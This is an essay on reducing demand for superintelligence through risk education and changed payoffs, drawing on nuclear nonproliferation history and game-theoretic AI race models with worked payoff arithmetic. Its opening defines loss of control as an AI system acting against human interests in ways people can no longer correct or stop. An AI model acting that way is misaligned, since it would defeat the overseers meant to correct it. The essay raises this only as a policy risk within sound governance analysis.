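# Reducing the demand for dangerous AI: risk education, changed payoffs and the evidence from other dual-use technologies

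## What demand-side measures are and how to tell whether they work

A demand-side measure aims to make an actor want a technology less, either by changing what it believes about the risks or by changing what it expects to gain or lose. A supply-side measure aims to keep an actor from getting the materials, equipment or knowledge it needs, whether or not it wants the technology. The distinction is common in the study of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. It also applies to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically important domains. Some researchers fear that superintelligence could bring a loss of control, in which a system acts against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop it. Governments could try to keep the means of building such a system out of reach, and they or anyone else could try to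 make potential builders less interested in building it.

Nuclear policy includes both supply-side and demand-side measures. Jon Wolfsthal, in an essay in Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), counts export controls among the supply-side efforts. His main demand-side example is the American alliance system, since a state that trusts the United States to defend it has less reason to build its own bomb.

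Supply-side proposals for AI are easy to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that states track high-end AI chips and prevent smuggling. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to hold back states that do not join. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) try to reduce demand instead, without restricting anyone's access to chips. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they try to persuade American policymakers that a race with China is a bad bet because the United States might lose it, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of whatever the winner builds.

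Many schemes combine demand-side and supply-side measures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Participating countries would share the benefits of AI widely, which would give others a reason to join, and would together withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out. A single measure can also affect both supply and demand. An export control restricts supply, but if it makes a programme much more expensive, it also makes starting one less attractive. A useful test of demand is whether the actor would go ahead with the programme if the missing equipment arrived tomorrow. If it would, its demand has not changed.

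### Two levers: beliefs and payoffs

Education changes what an actor believes about a risk, but not the risk itself. The other kind of measure changes payoffs, which are what an actor expects to gain or lose from a choice, given what others choose. The political scientist Scott Sagan recommended both to the US government in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). He suggested giving opponents of the bomb in other countries better estimates of what a weapons programme costs and more information about nuclear accidents. He also suggested deducting the estimated budget of any suspect programme from the country's international loans, and offering weapons scientists other work and sources of prestige.

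Advocates of a weapon can use education too. After China tested a bomb in 1964, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed an Indian arsenal partly because of its estimated cost, $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran the country's Atomic Energy Commission and wanted the weapon, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million. Sagan points out that this figure left out the reactors and separation plants, but legislators repeated it and Shastri had to rebuke them.

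Risk education can deter an actor only if the actor is ignorant or mistaken and the truth is discouraging. Changed payoffs can also influence an actor that already knows the danger and accepts it, but someone has to fund the reward or carry out the threat, and the actor has to believe that they will. How large the change in payoffs must be depends on what rivals are doing, which formal race models study.

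### Whose demand matters

Researchers, companies, governments and the public want different things from a technology. A researcher can often drop one project for another, though Sagan notes that weapons scientists favour new weapons because the work is exciting and keeps bringing their laboratories money and prestige. A company must satisfy investors and customers, and can expect a competitor to pick up whatever it abandons. A government worries about other governments. Members of the public rarely build the technology themselves, but they influence it through what they buy and whom they vote for. That influence does not always favour restraint. For example, public support for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi rose by a third in the month after India's nuclear test of May 1974.

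Warning that a technology is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe may persuade a researcher to work on something else, but it may also convince a defence ministry to get the technology before its enemies do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) claims that when military and national security leaders discuss such a technology in private, they ask "how do we get this first?" Outsiders cannot check this claim, but public statements suggest the same attitude. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!") and cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.

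Describing the danger to this audience may therefore do more harm than good unless the description also addresses what they expect to gain from AGI. *Keep the Future Human* disputes the assumption that a state that builds AGI will control it and become more powerful. A government that stopped believing this would have much less reason to race.

### Where demand comes from

Sagan's 1996 article gives three "models" of why states build nuclear weapons: security, domestic politics and norms. These models serve well as a general list of sources of demand for a dangerous technology.

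In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons because it faces a military threat it cannot meet any other way. Each new arsenal threatens another state, which then needs one too. States give up their programmes when the threat fades or when a nuclear-armed ally promises protection.

In the domestic politics model, states seek nuclear weapons because the weapons benefit groups inside the state, such as nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces and politicians who need a success. Sagan's main case is India. If China's 1964 test had frightened India into wanting a deterrent, one would expect India to have started a crash programme or searched hard for a foreign security guarantee. It did neither, and it did not test a bomb for ten years. When Indira Gandhi finally approved the test, the defence minister learned of the decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister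 48 hours before, which would be strange if the test was mainly a matter of national defence. Sagan concedes, however, that there is no firm evidence of her motives.

In the norms model, states acquire some weapons for status and identity, roughly as they acquire national airlines, because their leaders think a modern state or a great power has them. Sagan's example is France, whose leaders wanted to regain great-power rank after the Second World War. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European states could also have built a bomb, and most faced a Soviet threat at least as great, but they did not build one.

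Sagan accepted that the security model explains the largest number of cases. Scheinman (2021) reaches the same judgement, naming Pakistan, Israel, India and North Korea. The other two sources of demand still matter when choosing a measure, because a measure that reduces one source can increase another. An American promise to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally reduces the ally's fears, but it also shows that great powers rely on nuclear weapons. Sagan expected the conflict between these two effects to get worse. The three sources apply fairly well to AI, since a government may fear a rival's system, a laboratory may need the funding, and either may want to be seen in the lead.

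### The dispute over supply and demand

American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to work on supply or on demand, according to Jenkins, a former British diplomat. Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and other Manhattan Project scientists warned at the time that technical controls would only work temporarily. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp revived their case in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), published in the journal *International Security*. He examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic version without foreign help.

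Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered 21 centrifuge programmes and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins reports that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. In Kemp's view, technology was once a real barrier, but that barrier weakened during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him as explaining that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while states' own capabilities grew. He therefore wanted policy to focus again on states' motives for building weapons, namely threats, status and norms.

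Kemp did not want to abolish export controls. He granted that they slow programmes down, obstruct access to better centrifuges and routes to a bomb without centrifuges, and hinder badly organised states. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme. Scholars have also continued to study supply. Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* describes a recent wave of statistical research built around supply-side explanations. *Supply to Deny* reports studies in which nuclear assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons, so supply may itself create demand.

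The most persuasive part of Kemp's argument is that several states, including Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never went on to build a bomb. A lack of technology cannot explain their restraint. Kemp's article leaves the causes for others to explain, and in the MIT interview he suggested only that ties to the United States and norms against nuclear weapons "perhaps" account for it. The case for demand therefore rests partly on ruling out a lack of technology. It also depends on the technical goal staying fixed, whereas leading AI developers keep advancing. Controls on the newest chips could keep a rival behind them for longer than the history of the centrifuge suggests, even as older capabilities become cheap.

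### Five levels of evidence

Suppose that somebody tries a demand-side measure. Evidence of its effect can come at five levels, each nearer to the outcome that matters:

1. Knowledge: the audience has learned the fact.
2. Stated attitude: people say that they are worried, or that they oppose the technology.
3. Individual behaviour: a scientist drops a project, an engineer resigns, a customer stops buying.
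4. Policy: a company, a funder or a government changes its rules or its plans.
5. Construction: somebody builds the thing, or nobody does.

Measures that succeed at one level often have no effect at the next. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey in which AI practitioners described five systems they thought their organisations should have abandoned. The organisations carried on with all five. Policy can also be reversed. Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, halted India's preparations for a nuclear explosion. After he died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi, and the test followed within three years.

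Attitudes and policy can even move in opposite directions, so polls can be a misleading guide to what a government will do. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In polls that Sagan cites, support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. Parliament still voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and the last of the Soviet weapons had left the country by June 1996.

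### Why an unbuilt technology proves little

The fifth level matters most, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because different causes can produce the same outcome. An actor may not have built something because a measure changed its mind, or because it was unable to build it, like Libya, never much wanted it, or found that it did not work.

Forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without preventive measures. Squassoni's volume cites President Kennedy's warning in 1963 that as many as 25 more states might get nuclear weapons within a decade. A Defense Department memo from the same year predicted only eight more, for a total of twelve. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which looks like a great success compared with Kennedy's warning but a modest one compared with the memo's forecast.

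The choice of records also matters. Chappidi and Singh found ethical concerns behind 81 of 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI incidents. In their own survey, ethical concerns figured in only 3 of 17 cases, while development problems such as poor data or weak performance figured in 14. The survey was small, and its 17 cases include five systems that went ahead, but the gap still shows a selection effect, a distortion caused by observing atypical cases. An incident database collects scandals, and few outsiders hear about a project abandoned because of bad data. The systems were also ordinary AI, far from superintelligence.

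The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people also make the opposite error of underestimating restraint, because they forget the technologies that nobody built or assume that these could never have worked. He counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of his other examples are weaker. He attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the limited batteries of the time would explain it just as well.

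AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test. It looks for actors that could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Requiring a real temptation is sensible for any demand-side measure. Requiring that the harms not fall directly on the actor is too narrow here, because sanctions and warnings about loss of control work by showing the actor what it would suffer itself.

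Sagan's method is more useful for finding causes. He distrusted leaders' explanations and attempts to infer a threat from the decision it must have produced, so he checked whether the supposed cause came before the weapons work began. Historians often trace the French bomb to the humiliation of the Suez crisis in 1956, but France had begun secret weapons research in December 1954. President F. W. de Klerk said that South Africa needed a deterrent because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola in 1975, but South African scientists had started the preliminary research in 1971.

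Random assignment would be better still, and researchers can use it at the lower levels. In a survey experiment, they give randomly chosen respondents different information and compare the answers. They cannot do this with governments, so the evidence on policy and construction consists of dates, comparisons with similar states and records of who argued for what. Those records do not always survive. De Klerk's government burned the plans, design documents and decision history of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme before it told the public that the country had ever had the bomb.

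## A worked model of when a state would rather stop

Before a state gives up a dangerous technology, it has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how bad the danger must look before stopping becomes the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation for two states that could build superintelligence. It responds to critics of a moratorium, an agreed or self-imposed halt. One critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

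In the model each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Its prospects depend on five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research progress and wealth. At zero the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the first to build superintelligence is than the second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
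- The cost of loss of control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the system. At C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, is high when a lead or a burst of speed does little to settle who wins.
- The safety level, s, is the probability that the winner keeps control of what it has built. Roussel and colleagues set it at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

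In this model, pausing means taking every precaution instead of hurrying. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence in the end, but safely.

Depending on these values, the game has one of four results, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause. In "Preemption" both race, even if they know the race may end in ruin. In "Trust" each state will do what the other does. Both would prefer to pause together, but each fears being the only one to stop. In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

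### The arithmetic for two equal rivals

Suppose that two equal rivals compete for everything (Δ = 0, W = 1), with σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses gains a speed advantage of (1 − s)/σ = 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which changes its chance of winning to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−1.5)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.223) ≈ 0.82.

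Racing therefore adds 32 percentage points to its chance of winning. In return, each win now carries a 15 percent risk of forfeiting the prize and suffering C as well. Pausing alongside a pausing rival is the better choice if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 = 1/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59.

If the rival races, a state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. It should still pause if

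C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^(1.5) − 1) × 0.5 − 1 = 0.85/0.15 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.86.

This threshold is much higher because stopping alone does little for safety. When both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. When one stops, the other wins 82 percent of the time and the risk falls only to about 12 percent.

Halving the winner's advantage to W = 0.5 halves each formula's value before the 1 is subtracted, so the thresholds fall to 2.59 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.29 and 9.86 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 3.93.

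So with W = 1 the critics are right as long as C is below 1.59, since each state then gains by racing whatever the other does. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and in this range that would be rational. Above 8.86 both states stop without needing any assurance. Between the two thresholds they have a problem of trust. At C = 2, for example, a state can expect these payoffs:

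| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| It races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The state gains only 0.05 by pausing if its rival pauses too, and loses 0.19 if the rival races, so it should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the rival will. At C = 5, it needs to be only 20 percent sure. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make an agreement much easier to reach, even when that fear is far too weak to make a state stop alone.

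A lead complicates this. With Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and it will pause whatever the laggard does once C reaches about 1.35. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.56, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. At C = 2, then, these two could not agree to pause, although two equals could. Once C passes 3.56, the lead helps because the frontrunner pauses without needing reassurance and the laggard then pauses too.

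### What education and changed payoffs can move

Education works on C, or more exactly on the C that a government believes in. Changed payoffs work mainly on W, for instance by giving the loser a share of the benefits. The same formulas give the thresholds for other values, again with equal rivals:

| Change from the first example | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
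| None | C ≥ 1.59 | C ≥ 8.86 |
| W = 0.5 | C ≥ 0.29 | C ≥ 3.93 |
| σ = 0.2 | C ≥ 0.76 | C ≥ 2.16 |
| Racing risk 30%, with more speed | C ≥ 0.58 | C ≥ 21.27 |
| Racing risk 30%, same speed | C ≥ 0.29 | C ≥ 3.06 |
| Racing risk 1%, same speed | C ≥ 37.84 | C ≥ 171.34 |

Lowering W can lead a government to join a pause even if its opinion of the danger never changes. For example, a state with C = 1 races when W = 1 but will join a pause when W = 0.5.

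Education can also change the probability that a government assigns to catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues hold at 15 percent. They took that figure from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent likelihood of a disaster on this scale. The surveys support it only loosely, because they measured general forecasts about advanced AI rather than the danger a race would add. The equations also tie the risk to the speed gained by skipping precautions, so raising the risk also raises the speed, which is why the threshold for stopping alone jumps to 21.27 in the fourth row. But a government doesn't become faster by learning that racing is riskier than it thought. If its speed stays the same, doubling the risk lowers the threshold for a joint pause exactly as much as halving W does.

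Risk education may well matter more for how likely officials think catastrophe is than for how bad they think it would be. Many people would say human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that agreed, and accepted the 15 percent risk, ought to stop even if its rival kept racing. Neither the United States nor China has stopped, and one likely reason is that their officials think the risk is much smaller. At a 1 percent risk, even a joint pause makes sense only if catastrophe is at least about 38 times as bad as a safe win is good. Telling officials who believe the risk is that small, yet again, how terrible catastrophe would be might achieve little.

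Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is already rising, citing open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are evidence of growing concern, but not of the value of C or the probability that any government has in mind, and a country can set up a safety institute and still race.

### How a warning can raise the prize

If a warning tempts a defence ministry to race, it has raised W as well as C, because the abilities that would make an uncontrolled superintelligence destructive would also make a controlled one valuable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the case for racing assumes states know superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage. A state that did not know this would have no motive to race, so a warning about the danger could also supply the motive, as some warnings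 about earlier weapons did.

In the example with equal rivals, each increase of 0.1 in W requires C to rise by about 0.26 to keep a joint pause stable, or by about 0.99 to keep a state willing to stop alone. Take a government that starts at W = 0.5 and C = 1 and would join a pause. If a briefing on superintelligence raises its C to 1.5 and its W to 1, it will race despite being more afraid, because the C needed for it to join a pause has risen from 0.29 to 1.59.

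There is a little evidence that beliefs about the prize matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an "AGI". Participants who thought that the first to have AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response. But the participants brought their own views to the exercises, which therefore cannot show how a warning would have affected those views.

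A warning may also make a government more confident that superintelligence can be built at all. Roussel and colleagues find that such confidence favours racing, and in the table, lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the threshold for stopping alone from 2.16 to 8.86. This result is less secure than the one about W. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it, and σ only determines how much a lead or extra speed is worth. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible would think both the prize and the catastrophe less likely.

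Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes another way for a warning to backfire. If a state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra reason to get there first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' probabilities of being safe. With a loss of 10 and a difference of ten percentage points, the premium is 1, which equals the value of a safe win in Roussel's units. Convincing this state that a catastrophe would be worse therefore makes it hurry more. A warning would slow it down only by weakening its belief that its own system would be safer.

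### Where other race models differ

Roussel and colleagues built on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which any number of teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity" corresponds to W. If differences in capability can matter as much as cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams with maximum enmity that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With five such teams it is 80 percent, and with two teams and half the enmity it is zero. If the two teams with maximum enmity know how capable they are, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent.

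Armstrong and colleagues give disaster a value of 0 and never value a rival's success below that. In Roussel's terms, they fix C at zero, so teaching states how bad disaster would be changes nothing in their model. Reducing enmity or merging teams can still help. The two papers differ about education largely because Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be much worse than defeat.

Katzke and Futerman accept the premise that the winner takes everything, and conclude that it makes racing irrational. A race for such a prize could provoke a pre-emptive attack, it leaves less time to learn how to control the system, and even a successful project could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should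 hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. In Roussel's model at C = 2, it needs 79 percent. The lower threshold comes mostly from the payoff of 10, which Katzke and Futerman chose only as an illustration. In another of their examples, a government sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the government does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

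Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, have two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either of them accelerates, both pay an expected cost c. Acceleration is the best choice whatever the rival does if

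(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they have a problem of trust. Both countries suffer c even if the cautious one finishes first, so neither country can reduce the danger by holding back alone, and no value of c, however large, makes a country stop while its rival accelerates. Roussel's threshold of 8.86 exists only because a cautious winner is safe in their model.

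Tan goes further and concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when states deploy AGI. Leader and follower suffer the same loss with the same probability, so the loss cancels out when a state compares leading with following. That comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. The conclusion is convincing for a state that is certain its rival is about to launch, but much less convincing earlier, while both could still wait. Tan also reads the RAND model as describing the choice before a race begins, and if that reading is right, education has to come early.

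Another disagreement is about what the states would be agreeing to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a joint pause to mean that nobody builds superintelligence. An agreement can then hold at a 10 percent risk of doom if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. At Roussel's 15 percent, the ratio would have to be at least about 5.7, well above 1.59, because a pause in this sense means giving up the prize altogether. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, since no state can lose to a rival that has really stopped. Promising to treat the loser well would therefore do little to keep a true ban in place, though it could help a lot in sustaining an agreement to proceed slowly.

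### Limits of the two-state model

Roussel's states choose once, but real governments can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. This matches Roussel's thresholds for equal rivals, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on states choosing only once. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

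Repeated play makes cooperation easier in some models but not in others. In the RAND report, it helps if AGI seems far off and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, finds that repeated play worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, as does the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time.

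More competitors usually make restraint harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several companies that each bear only part of the danger their speed creates. Adding companies makes each one race harder, if the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If one company slows down, the others slow down too, but by less. With three companies and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, a common limit on research would cut the risk to about 4 percent. Gan attributes most of the difference to competition for the prize, a finding that favours lowering W. But Gan set the strength of that competition to match the assumed speed of the race, so the finding partly reflects that choice.

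Roussel's two states also share the same C. Suppose instead that a campaign convinces one of two equal rivals that C is 10 while the other still believes it is 1. With W = 1, the convinced state stops and the other keeps going. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 12 percent, and the unconvinced state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. Officials who foresee this have a reason to resist the campaign at home until it is also working abroad.

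Finally, the model treats each state as a single person. Roussel and colleagues mention American presidential elections, which can reward a government for decisions that harm the country later. The domestic sources of demand that Sagan described are a deeper problem, because the prize for a laboratory or a minister may be a budget or an election win. A treaty that makes second place safer for the country would not make up for losing either one.

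## Nuclear weapons: protection by allies and the threat of sanctions

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 or the twelve that the Defense Department forecast. Dozens more have the money and skill to build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

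The United States promised to defend its allies, and from the 1970s it threatened to cut off support to countries that tried to build a nuclear weapon. Both policies aimed to reduce demand and could account for part of the difference, but so could export restrictions by suppliers and the fact that some governments never wanted a bomb. More than 190 countries have also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and only North Korea has left. Sceptics reply that most countries joined because they had no plans for a bomb. CSIS thinks the treaty probably restrained some of them, since inspections make a secret programme easier to detect and punish, but concedes that nobody can measure the effect because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Estimates of the effects of security guarantees and sanctions have the same weakness.

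### How a promise of protection works

A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, sometimes with nuclear weapons. It reduces the payoff from building a national arsenal, because if American weapons already deter an ally's enemies, the ally's own weapons would add less protection and still cost a great deal. But the ally has to believe the promise, and no court can make the United States keep it. Sukin's *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* quotes Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister from 1964 to 1970, who thought it took only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans.

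In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) argues that allies judge an American promise of protection less by its wording than by the American troops on their soil. Those troops would be fighting from the first day of a war, and their presence gives Washington some control over the ally's actions. That control matters because an ally may provoke its neighbours if the promise is strong, or arm itself if the promise is weak. Lanoszka expects allies to take more interest in nuclear weapons when the United States withdraws many troops without their agreement.

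A fair test of security guarantees compares protected states with unprotected ones that are otherwise similar. The United States protected many rich, technically advanced countries on the front line of the Cold War, and these had more reason and more ability to build a bomb than most. Raw counts can therefore make guarantees look ineffective even if they work. Of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them, compared with one of seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

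Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, tried to test this by comparing many countries statistically and looking more closely at South Korea between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig, who edited the journal issue, explain that most of its contributors distinguished between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons. The distinction matters because a guarantee might prevent one step and not another. The United States also chose its allies, and no statistical comparison can fully correct for that. It may have given its firmest promises to governments that were unlikely to build a bomb anyway, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are, or to those most tempted to build one, which would make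 them look less effective.

### South Korea in the 1970s

The United States had a defence treaty with South Korea and kept ground troops and tactical nuclear weapons there. South Korea still started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 of the troops. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States pressed President Park Chung-hee to stop, using his country's dependence on American support, including help with nuclear power, as leverage. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1976.

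Jimmy Carter then became president after promising to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. Lanoszka reports that in mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could prevent weapons work by giving his country the same "nuclear umbrella policy" as Japan. The ambassador thought this was nonsense, because South Korea already had one, and complained to Washington of ignorance at senior levels of the South Korean government. The treaty could not reassure people who did not know or did not believe that it covered them. Carter later abandoned the withdrawal and South Korea never built a bomb, though it was still violating nuclear safeguards in the early 1980s.

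The dates support the idea that doubts about protection create demand, since the programme followed one troop withdrawal and a new scare followed the announcement of another. But they don't show that restored protection ended the demand. South Korea gave up the French plant under pressure, without getting the lost troops back. Carter's reversal in 1979 removed one motive, but Park, the programme's main sponsor, was assassinated a few months later, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

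Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to deter interest in nuclear weapons than to eliminate it. An ally that wants a bomb because it fears abandonment will want one more if its protector threatens to leave. Threats to its economy or its access to technology avoid this problem, but they work only on an ally that depends on the protector for both. South Korea depended on the United States for both and its programme had not got far, so it was easy to pressure. The United States had much more trouble with West Germany and Japan, which both kept the ability to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel.

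### Allies that built anyway

Britain and France both built nuclear weapons and belonged to NATO. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed, so it is a poor test of whether a security guarantee can prevent a weapons programme. France is a better test because it had been in NATO for more than five years when its secret weapons research began.

Narang (2014) attributes the British and French arsenals to doubts about the American commitment to defend allies. The same commitment seemed to work better in Asia, where Japan, Taiwan and South Korea "did not pursue nuclear weapons", and Narang explains the difference by the design of the alliance institutions, which affects how believable the commitment is. But South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes, and the United States had to press them to stop. Timing may explain more of the contrast than institutions do. Britain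 and France built their weapons before the NPT and the American sanctions laws of the 1970s, and they were harder to coerce.

Sukin raises the opposite worry, that an ally may believe the promise of protection and be frightened by it. If the protector is eager to use force, the ally could be drawn into a war on its own territory that it would have avoided. In the 1950s, some British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly so that they could restrain the United States, which they thought might start a world war over Asia.

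To test this, Sukin ran a survey experiment with 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021. Respondents imagined a Russian attack on a NATO country. They were randomly assigned to read that British military officials thought an American response was very likely or very unlikely, and that it would be nuclear or conventional. Sukin then asked them all whether they approved of more British investment in nuclear weapons. The table shows the share who did. Sukin reports three of the figures, and the fourth follows from her regression estimates.

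| American response | Very likely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 36% | 33% |
| Conventional | 30% | about 37% |

A believable nuclear promise was associated with slightly more support for British nuclear weapons, as Sukin predicted, and a believable conventional promise with less, as the older theory of reassurance predicts. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The evidence that the two effects differ is somewhat stronger, but it reached the 5 percent significance level in only one of her three models. Respondents were also judging whether to add to an arsenal that Britain has had for seventy years, which is a much easier step than building a first bomb. The experiment makes it plausible that guarantees can backfire, but doesn't show that one has ever led a country to acquire nuclear weapons. The conventional result, if it holds up, fits Lanoszka's view that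 troops reassure allies better than nuclear weapons do.

### Why successful threats are hard to see

Sanctions have a poor reputation as a way of stopping nuclear programmes. By Nicholas Miller's count in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), sanctions stopped a programme that had already started in three of 22 cases, about 14 percent (reported in a set of reviews of the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues, *Roundtable XI-9*, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002.

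Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this count leaves out the successes. Before starting a programme, a leader considers how the United States would respond. If the country depends heavily on American trade, aid or troops, and the threat is credible, the leader never starts, so there is nothing to sanction. Leaders with little to lose start anyway. The United States then imposes sanctions on governments that have already decided they can bear them, and the sanctions fail.

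Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and 15 of them depend on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions keeps 14 of the 15 from starting a programme. The fifteenth doubts the threat and starts one, but gives it up when sanctions are imposed. The five independent governments start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions will find one success in six, although the policy prevented 14 programmes and ended another.

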